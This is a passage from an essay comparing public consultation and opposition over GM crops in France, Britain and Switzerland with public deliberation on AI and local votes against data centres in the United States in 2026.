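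In November 1997 the French government announced a consensus conference on GM organisms. In the same press release, it said it would allow farmers to grow an insect-resistant GM maize. Eight environmental, farming and consumer groups accused it of consulting people to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Industry representatives privately agreed that the timing undermined the conference. The government also allowed six months to organise the conference, about half the time the Danish Board considered necessary, and held it in June 1998, while France was hosting the football World Cup.

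### Britain's GM Nation? debate

The British debate grew out of an argument about field trials. The government had begun testing how GM crops affected farmland wildlife, and the seed companies had agreed not to sell the crops until the results came out. According to The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?*, a government advisory commission said in 2001 that the trials should not be the only basis for the decision and called for a public debate. The government agreed and promised to consider the views of ordinary people as well as those of its expert advisers, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006).

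An independent board with members from both sides of the GM dispute ran the debate. In November 2002 the board held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for people who were not already active on the issue. Participants' comments shaped the questions for the main debate, which ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

Anyone could attend the public meetings. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that about 1,000 people went to six large meetings across the country. Councils and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held an estimated 600. In all, about 20,000 people took part in meetings, and the debate's website had more than 24,000 visitors.

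People could also fill in a questionnaire, on paper or online, and 36,557 did. GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints the official analysis. Of the respondents, 54% said growing GM crops in Britain would never be acceptable, 18% would accept it only if the crops could not contaminate others, and 2% would accept it in any circumstances. Only 8% were happy to eat GM food. Some 93% thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did, and 87% were not confident that anyone was regulating it carefully.

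The organisers knew that people with strong views were more likely to come to meetings, so they also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population. These people formed ten groups, which each met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, they read about GM crops and kept diaries. According to Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they shared many of the other participants' worries but were less certain, and they wanted to delay GM crops rather than ban them permanently. After the two weeks, they were both more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

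The board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage more with GM issues. This finding is tentative because it comes from 77 people, and there was no similar comparison group that hadn't done the reading. But it is further evidence against the idea that people oppose GM crops because they know too little about them.

### Whether the debate represented the public

Biotechnology companies rejected the results. "Public meetings do not equal public opinion", said Paul Rylott, who spoke for the industry. In a letter to Nature, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend also challenged the board's use of the 77 recruits as evidence that the general public shared the values of the people who had come forward.

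The board had looked for signs of an organised campaign and found that only three of 200 sampled questionnaires contained an identical list of questions. It also found that 69% of respondents had never been to a meeting on GM issues before the debate, and that their answers resembled those of the other respondents. These checks do not answer the objection, because a person can feel strongly about GM food without ever going to a meeting, and someone with no strong feelings is unlikely to fill in a form about it.

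Rowe, Horlick-Jones and their colleagues officially evaluated the debate, though the organisers did not pay them. They commissioned a survey that put the questionnaire's statements to a representative sample of the public. People who took part in the debate were more negative about GM food than the British public as a whole. About 36% of those surveyed opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The debate therefore exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed, but correctly showed that opponents far outnumbered supporters.

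The evaluators also judged the debate against standards from earlier research, such as whether it was independent, began early, had enough resources and influenced policy. Participants enjoyed the large meetings and mostly thought the organisers ran them fairly. But there was too little time, and the organisers had not made their aims clear. The first workshop took place before the evaluators received a final list of objectives.

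The organisers had started with a budget of £250,000 and persuaded the government to double it. Michael Meacher, who lost his job as environment minister during the debate, still called the funding "parsimonious" in an Open University recording. He thought the government did not want too many people to join in. He may have had a grievance, but others shared his view of the budget. According to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the exercise innovative but underfunded and "an opportunity missed".

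### The farm-scale trials and the decision of 2004

The field trials compared two ways of controlling weeds. For each crop, researchers divided about 60 to 70 fields in half. The farmer planted an ordinary variety in one half and sprayed it as usual, then planted a herbicide-tolerant GM variety in the other half and sprayed it with the matching weedkiller. The researchers counted the weeds, seeds and insects in both halves.

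The results for three crops came out in October 2003. The GM halves of the beet and spring oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects such as butterflies. In maize, the GM halves had more weeds and more of some insects. The weedkillers caused these differences, not the inserted genes. The maize comparison also made the GM crop look better than it otherwise would have, because most farmers had sprayed their ordinary maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to ban.

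The board had tried to time the public debate so that people could discuss these results. Its chairman, Malcolm Grant, expected them in mid-July, according to GMWatch's *UK GM debate to include crop trials* (2003). They came out three months later, after the board had delivered its report. The government's scientific review of GM crops also appeared just after the debate ended. Andrew George, an opposition politician, said in Green Liberal Democrats' *GM PUBLIC DEBATE WAS A FIG LEAF* (2003) that the government should repeat the debate now that people had more information.

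In March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban on GM crops. The government would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape as farmers had managed them in the trials. It would allow one GM maize, provided farmers grew it as in the trials and Bayer, which owned it, supplied new evidence once atrazine was no longer used. Bayer withdrew the maize that month, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers never grew it commercially.

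The decision matched the trial results crop by crop, and Rowe and colleagues saw no clear sign that the debate had affected it. That may be slightly too harsh. According to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*, the government also promised to consult on compensating farmers for contaminated crops and on a stricter limit for GM traces in organic food. Contamination had been one of the public's main worries. But the government did not say how it had weighed the 93% who thought profit drove the technology. Most participants got the result they wanted because Bayer gave up, so they had little reason to think the government had listened.

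### The Swiss vote and moratorium

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on changing the constitution if they collect 100,000 signatures in 18 months. In 1998 two-thirds of voters rejected a proposal to ban GM animals, the release of any GM organism and the related patents. Campaigners then proposed a narrower measure that would keep GM crops and animals out of Swiss farming for five years. The government and Parliament recommended rejecting it. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved it, including a majority in every canton. Turnout was about 42%.

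The government had to obey the result, but scientists could still run field trials. A national research programme concluded in 2012 that GM crops posed no special danger to health or the environment. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, and has now extended it five times, most recently in 2025, to the end of 2030. The government also published a draft law that year that would let breeders apply to grow some gene-edited plants.

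The vote directly authorised only the first five years. Elected politicians added the other twenty, and some yes voters may have wanted only a pause. Still, the vote avoided the main weakness of GM Nation?, since every Swiss citizen of voting age could take part and everyone knew beforehand what effect the result would have. In two separate votes, the Swiss rejected a ban that would have affected medical research but accepted one limited to farming, which suggests that the scope of a question matters.

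A binding vote has its own drawbacks. Campaigners wrote the question, and voters could answer only yes or no, so people who would accept GM crops under certain conditions could not say so. The conflict also continued after the vote, and in 2008 masked activists destroyed part of a legal trial of GM wheat in Zurich. There is little evidence on whether the vote led Swiss people to trust their regulators more.

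### Brian Wynne's criticism of consultation

The sociologist Brian Wynne, one of the PABE researchers, thought Britain's new enthusiasm for consultation had missed the cause of the distrust. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he argues that officials had stopped blaming opposition on ignorance of genetics but now blamed it on other public failings. People supposedly did not trust science enough, did not understand that science is uncertain, or did not appreciate its benefits. Each explanation let officials see consultation as a way to change the public's attitude without examining their own.

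Wynne's main example is the government's ten-year plan for science, published in July 2004. It promised debate early in a technology's development, so that public scepticism would not hold the technology back later. It also said people would discuss the "impacts" of new science, such as effects on health and the environment. Wynne objects that this left out the purpose of the research. A person could discuss whether a GM crop would harm butterflies, but not whether anyone needed the crop or whether the money should go to something else. He thinks officials did this out of habit, not to deceive anyone.

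GM Nation? supports his argument only in part. Its workshops let ordinary people choose the issues, and its questionnaire asked directly about profit and the public interest. But the government assigned the science and the economics to two separate reviews, and then explained its decision mostly by the crops' effects on weeds and wildlife. Officials did not have to answer the questions people raised about the purpose of GM crops.

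Who takes part also matters more when a public meeting covers purposes. An expert can correct a mistaken claim about how a weedkiller affects butterflies, however few people attend, but nobody can correct the participants' view of what farming is for. If they differ from everyone else, their view will misrepresent the public. Wynne's proposal therefore works better with randomly invited citizens than with open meetings. Wynne does not test whether people would trust institutions more if officials discussed purposes with them.

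### Public deliberation on AI

AI companies and governments have tried several ways of asking the public about AI:

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population | Anthropic later added one principle to Claude's rules |
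| Grants for democratic input (2023–24) | OpenAI chose the theme, and ten teams designed their own exercises | Different groups for each team | OpenAI formed a team to collect public input |
| Taiwan's online assembly (2024) | The digital ministry | About 450 people, recruited by random text message | Parliament passed a law on fraudulent advertisements |
| Survey on model behaviour (2025) | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI revised parts of its rules for models |
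| Forum on AI agents (2025) | Stanford University and several technology companies | Members of the public in India and the United States | The results did not bind the companies |

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written list of principles called a constitution. For Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a new list, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained a small experimental model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and did equally well on language and math tests.

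Anthropic did not release that model. In March 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. The public had influenced one line of a document that the company could replace whenever it wanted. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting people, and said at the start that the results would not bind it. Its 2025 survey had a more visible effect. Participants ranked possible model answers to contentious requests, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its published rules. It changed some rules and explained why it had rejected or postponed other suggestions. The British government never gave participants in GM Nation? such a direct reply. But OpenAI chose which requests to ask about, and no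 law required it to respond.

The Stanford forum was a deliberative poll, in which people answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer again. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method shows what people think after they have had time to consider an issue. Stanford ran the forum with companies including Meta and Microsoft, and asked what AI agents should be allowed to do for their users. Nobody asked the participants whether companies should be building more powerful agents at all. In the exercises run by Anthropic and OpenAI, too, people could help decide how a chatbot behaves but not whether the company should train the next one.

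Taiwan's assembly came closest to changing a public decision. Criminals were using faked videos of celebrities to advertise investment scams, and the ministry asked people what to do. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers. Parliament passed a law requiring this about four months later, in July 2024. Ministers already wanted to act against the scams, so the assembly may have strengthened their case more than it changed their minds. Like the first Danish conference, the assembly also considered a narrow question that the government had the power to act on.

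### Timing, scope and a duty to respond

Research offers only modest support for the claim that consulting the public makes decisions more legitimate. *Analysis of a normative framework* (Rowe et al., 2008) cites an earlier review that found little compelling evidence for the benefits often claimed for consultation. Few organisers had evaluated their exercises carefully enough to know whether they produced those benefits.

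The evidence is strongest for a duty to respond to public advice. In 2023 Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere published an experiment in which 3,102 people in Belgium read about different ways of making a political decision. Support for the political system was higher when the government consulted a citizens' panel and followed its advice than when politicians decided alone. If the government rejected the panel's advice, support was lower than if it had not consulted a panel at all. The decisions were imaginary, and the experiment did not show whether a good explanation would have reduced the loss of support. But the result fits the cynicism that the Open University found among GM Nation? participants, who could not see how their views would affect policy.

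The evidence on timing comes only from comparing cases. Denmark consulted people while Parliament could still choose what to fund, but France consulted them after announcing its choice, and only the French were accused of staging the exercise for show. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also acted early. In 1976 its mayor called a public hearing on genetic engineering on the same evening the US government announced safety guidelines for the research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that a local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and that a complete ban was possible if the board could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted stricter requirements than the federal ones, including laboratory inspections.

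Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and according to the article, public participation built the necessary trust. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted companies there anyway. The case still shows that strict local rules need not drive an industry away.

The evidence on scope is the weakest, because nobody has compared similar exercises that did and did not let people discuss a technology's purpose. The case for a broad scope depends mostly on what people in the PABE groups said they wanted. Organisers also have to match the scope to what the sponsor can decide. A company can ask people how its chatbot should answer questions about politics and then change the chatbot. But one company cannot settle whether anyone should build AI that can do its own research, because its rivals could carry on. A government or legislature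 would have to ask that question.

For such a question, a randomly invited panel would represent the public better than open meetings. The panel should be free to add questions, as the Danish panels were. The government should convene it before approving or funding the work, and the law should set a deadline for publishing a reply to each recommendation. Elected politicians would still make the decision. After surveying Danish members of parliament, Joss (1998) similarly argued in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* that public participation should assist elected institutions, not replace them.

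## Where GM crops and AI differ

A lesson from GM crops applies to AI only if the two technologies share the feature the lesson depends on. People who have compared them mostly agree about what happened in Europe but give opposite advice, because some see the refusal of GM crops as a warning and others as a model. The technologies also differ in ways that weaken some lessons and strengthen others.

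### A warning or a model

*Genetically Modified Organisms*, an article from AI Pulse, a project at UCLA's law school, calls the GM story a "precautionary tale" for AI governance. It describes a technology that could be either GM crops or AI. The technology is long-awaited and led mainly by American companies, and most scientists and policymakers consider it safe, though some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) quotes the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, then the newly elected president of the British Science Association, warning of a "real danger" that the public would turn on AI as it had on GM.

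Harrison (2023) estimated in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt in GM approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, also wrote a longer study of the GM campaign after 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. Historians can correct an account of events, but the estimate remains a personal judgement because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

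In the longer study, Harrison argued that the GM campaign succeeded with fairly small protests because other conditions favoured it. BSE and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy, although neither showed that GM food was harmful. Green parties held office in several countries, and each national government could act alone. AI campaigners had no comparable allies in 2023, so Harrison expected a pause in AI development to be hard to win soon. Pressure on companies also looked unpromising, because AI has too many uses to boycott and its developers were not relying on quick profits.

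One objection to the study was that it should have said Europe regulated GM crops too heavily. Harrison agreed that the regulation was too heavy but had set out to ask whether protests work, and a campaign can be effective even if its aim is mistaken. Another objection was that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than seed companies ever did, and that politicians consider AI vital to national competitiveness.

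Events since 2023 have partly confirmed the point about lobbying. Harrison thought AI companies were then probably spending no more than the biotechnology industry had, but the AI industry has since spent heavily on elections through the political fund Leading the Future. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the fund's network had little to show for its spending after the November midterms. Campaigners have also gained allies in the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, who both want to pause data centre construction.

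### Whether Europe's refusal failed

Critics of European policy consider it a damaging overreaction. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that the EU wrote burdensome rules for hazards nobody had found, and that European agricultural biotechnology largely collapsed as a result. Aerni's *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* (2019) links the policy to growing hostility to expertise. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) welcomes the EU's new law on gene-edited plants as a first step out of "decades of precautionary red tape".

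In 2011, Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated that European farmers would earn between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they could grow GM maize, cotton, soybean, oilseed rape and sugar beet. The estimate assumes that farmers would plant the crops wherever they had a practical need for them. The gain would be smaller if buyers paid less for a GM harvest, as American buyers did for beet sugar.

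Even the higher figure is well under 1% of the value of EU farm output. But it covers only farmers' earnings from crops that already existed. It leaves out any crops European scientists might have developed if the industry had stayed, and any effect on poorer countries that followed Europe's example. These losses could be much larger, but they are much harder to estimate.

The opposing view is that Europeans lost little by rejecting GM crops because the crops offered them little. Gurian-Sherman (2016) argues in *Lessons from the GE Crop Debate* that after twenty years GM crops had not delivered the promised improvements in production, nutrition and the environment. The National Academies' finding that American yields had not risen faster than before the crops were introduced gives this some support, though many farmers who adopted them did benefit.

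Europe's refusal of GM crops is hard to call democratic. Supermarkets acted when only a minority of customers had asked them to, and five governments blocked approvals without passing a law. The Swiss vote of 2005 is a better example of a democratic refusal. Europe also rejected GM farming and GM-labelled food more completely than it rejected the crops themselves, since it kept importing GM soya for animal feed.

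A society can legitimately refuse a technology and still lose a lot by it, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. If the main failure was the loss of useful crops, AI developers should learn to win people over before the first scare. If Europe's refusal was a success, the lesson is to make sure people can still refuse AI.

The EU could loosen its rules in 2026 because new crops could still be grown, whereas nobody can undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. This is a reason for caution with the most capable models. But delay could also do more harm than it did with GM crops if AI produces new medicines, since a patient who needs one may not be able to wait.

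### Developers who warn about their own products

Monsanto told the public that its crops were safe and exaggerated how long it had been testing them, whereas AI's leading figures have warned the public about their own technology. The Washington Examiner's *The existential threats to artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei among those who have described ways AI could threaten jobs, democracy or civilisation.

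Zhang and Dafoe compared AI with GM food because, in both cases, people have to rely on experts to judge the risks. But someone who trusts the experts today will conclude that GM maize is safe to eat and that AI may be extremely dangerous, because the people building it say so. Public worry about AI is therefore harder to dismiss as ignorance. The case for checking a model before release is also stronger than it was for GM foods in 1992, when the FDA could at least argue that it had no evidence of special danger from them.

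The warnings also complicate the advice to be honest about uncertainty. The PABE participants resented officials who denied that any uncertainty existed. AI developers have gone beyond admitting uncertainty and warned that AI may be dangerous, yet most young Americans in the CNBC poll did not trust the industry's leaders. Gradient Flow, a technology blog, suggests that people hear the companies arguing that AI may be dangerous and that the companies must therefore build it faster. If so, a developer that admits a danger also has to show what it will do, or stop doing, because of it.

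Companies in both industries misjudged how the public saw them. According to Mohorčich, GM firms considered their work humanitarian and good for the environment, and the opposition surprised them. Axios found that the public's negative opinions also surprised executives at several frontier AI companies, although they had been warning people about AI for years.

### Benefits that people can see

Hardly any shoppers missed GM ingredients when supermarkets dropped them, but the many Americans who use chatbots every day would notice losing them. So AI is unlikely to repeat the European pattern, in which a product vanishes from shops within about a year.

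An AI developer can lose the public's trust without losing its customers. British retailers could tell from falling sales that shoppers had turned against GM tomato paste, but an AI company may get no such warning. Oversight of AI therefore has to depend more on law and less on the market than the supermarkets' example might suggest. Restrictions need not take away the AI tools people already use, because a limit on training stronger models would leave today's chatbots running.

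Even when people can see a benefit from AI, most of it may go to others. Gradient Flow points out that many people have used a chatbot to draft an email but do not consider it as essential as electricity. They may also see threatened jobs and new industrial buildings well before they see the cures companies have promised.

### Products that change within months

The National Academies could examine twenty years of evidence on GM crops because the main traits had hardly changed, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. Pioneer waited more than twelve years for a European decision on its insect-resistant maize and never received one. An AI model delayed that long would be obsolete by the time officials approved it.

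The speed at which AI models are replaced weakens the case for copying the EU's authorisation procedure and for consulting the public about a single product. About sixteen months passed between the first GM Nation? workshops and the British government's decision. A citizens' panel on a similar schedule would finish after the models it had discussed were obsolete. It would do better to consider longer-lasting questions, such as what evidence of safety a developer must provide or which decisions a machine should never make.

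A developer can change a hosted AI model overnight, whereas a seed stays the same after a farmer buys it. This makes the model's mistakes easier to correct, but it also makes earlier safety tests less informative. American auditors wanted regulators to keep checking GM crops after approval, and their argument is stronger for AI models, which keep changing after release.

Companies partly choose how fast AI develops, so regulators do not have to accept the pace as fixed. If a test takes two months and developers want to release a model every month, officials could make them wait. Most Americans say AI is developing too quickly, and many of them might welcome the delay.

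### AI as a strategic asset

The United States fought Europe's GM policy at the World Trade Organization to defend its exports, whereas governments treat AI as a source of national power. Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, quotes President Trump's warning in December 2025 that interference by fifty states would leave American leadership in AI "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY". Nelson argues that using federal power to override the states is highly interventionist, though the administration presents it as deregulation.

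A country that stops developing AI is still exposed to the AI that others build, as is an American state that bans a dangerous model. Refusing to develop AI therefore protects a country's people less than refusing GM crops protected Europeans, so governments have a stronger reason to reject that option. Some limits on frontier AI would need agreement between countries, whereas European governments could keep GM maize out of their fields without it.

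Governments can restrain a technology even when it has strategic value. Harrison points to Sweden, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968, and to Kazakhstan, where protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. But Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of Sweden's decision by only 1 to 15 percentage points, much less than the estimate for Europe's halt on GM crops. The estimate for President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is higher than Sweden's, at 20 to 40 points. These figures are rougher than the one for GM crops because Harrison spent only a few hours on each case.

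A government that counts on AI for military advantage may regulate AI developers poorly, because it has a more serious version of the USDA's conflict between promoting farming and regulating it. This strengthens the case for an independent regulator like Australia's. The campaign group Testbiotech (2026), which opposes looser rules on gene editing, fears that the conflict will spread back to biotechnology, as countries competing to combine AI with genetic engineering accept environmental risks for strategic reasons.

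### Who is able to refuse

Employers, banks and government agencies choose AI systems that affect many other people, much as supermarkets chose whether to sell GM food. But these organizations have much less reason to refuse the technology. Supermarkets had little to lose by refusing GM food, whereas a company that uses AI to screen job applicants saves money. Labels and consumer choice therefore protect people less than they did with food, and a legal right to have a person review an AI system's decision matters more.

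Americans who object to AI have found another way to refuse it, by opposing data centres locally. Frontier models need enormous data centres, which usually require a local permit. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC figures showing that voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres in the November elections. It also cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in the industry's favour. In Ohio, ten cities and villages restricted large data centres through their charters, and Ruddock reports that several of these measures won more than 70% of the vote.

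### How much local opposition has stopped

Counts of blocked, delayed or canceled data center projects differ widely. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae counted only outright cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion for the investment halted that quarter.

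Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives $130 billion for the same quarter, about twice that figure, and at least $260 billion for the year to early October. Heatmap searched public records and local news for projects that developers cancelled after sustained opposition. It considers its figures an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. It also found that developers had cancelled about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026.

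These are large sums, but the industry is still growing. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports about $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations counted by Heatmap equal about 9% of that. The loss of computing power is probably smaller, since a developer that gives up in one town can build in another. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Moody's expected six large technology companies to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

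Developers may find it harder to move as the restrictions spread. New York imposed a one-year pause on new data centres in July, and *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared other Democratic states would follow. Texas, where many developers might have expected a welcome, has since paused new connections to its electricity grid while it audits projects. Some places acted before any developer had applied, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Harpersville, Alabama, for example, adopted a six-month pause after companies approached neighbouring towns. British supermarkets also copied one another, though they were competing for customers.

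### What a vote against a data centre can achieve

A person may vote against a data centre without objecting to AI. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. In a June Heatmap Pro poll (Fortune, 2026), seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes, but many people would also oppose a warehouse or a power station there. Gradient Flow argues that the opposition goes beyond ordinary objections to local building because it includes people with no project nearby. For them, a data centre stands for a technology they think companies are imposing without consent. Both motives probably influenced voters, but local ballot results cannot show how many had each one.

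The votes still have a better claim to be democratic than the supermarkets' decisions, because residents could vote for or against restrictions, and in most places a clear majority voted for them. But higher authorities and wealthy companies can overturn a local refusal. When San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centres, a state senator promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not afford to keep fighting.

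The federal government could also intervene. President Trump condemned New York's pause, and Overcash (2026), in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, urges him to use existing federal powers to override such measures. States may be less willing to overrule their towns. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) notes that states have overridden local restrictions on housing, but argues that they are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as a data centre. If the federal government did override the bans, it might get the data centres built, but it might also confirm people's suspicion that they are not allowed to refuse them.

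Local opposition gives people bargaining power. Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint", according to Axios. Towns that once offered tax breaks can now demand that developers pay for power lines, limit noise and disclose the terms of a deal. But a planning board cannot check whether a model is safe, and a ban treats careful and reckless developers alike. A ban also doesn't control how anyone uses AI. A resident of Granville, Ohio, who voted for the town's restrictions may still work for an employer that has bought an AI system running in another state.
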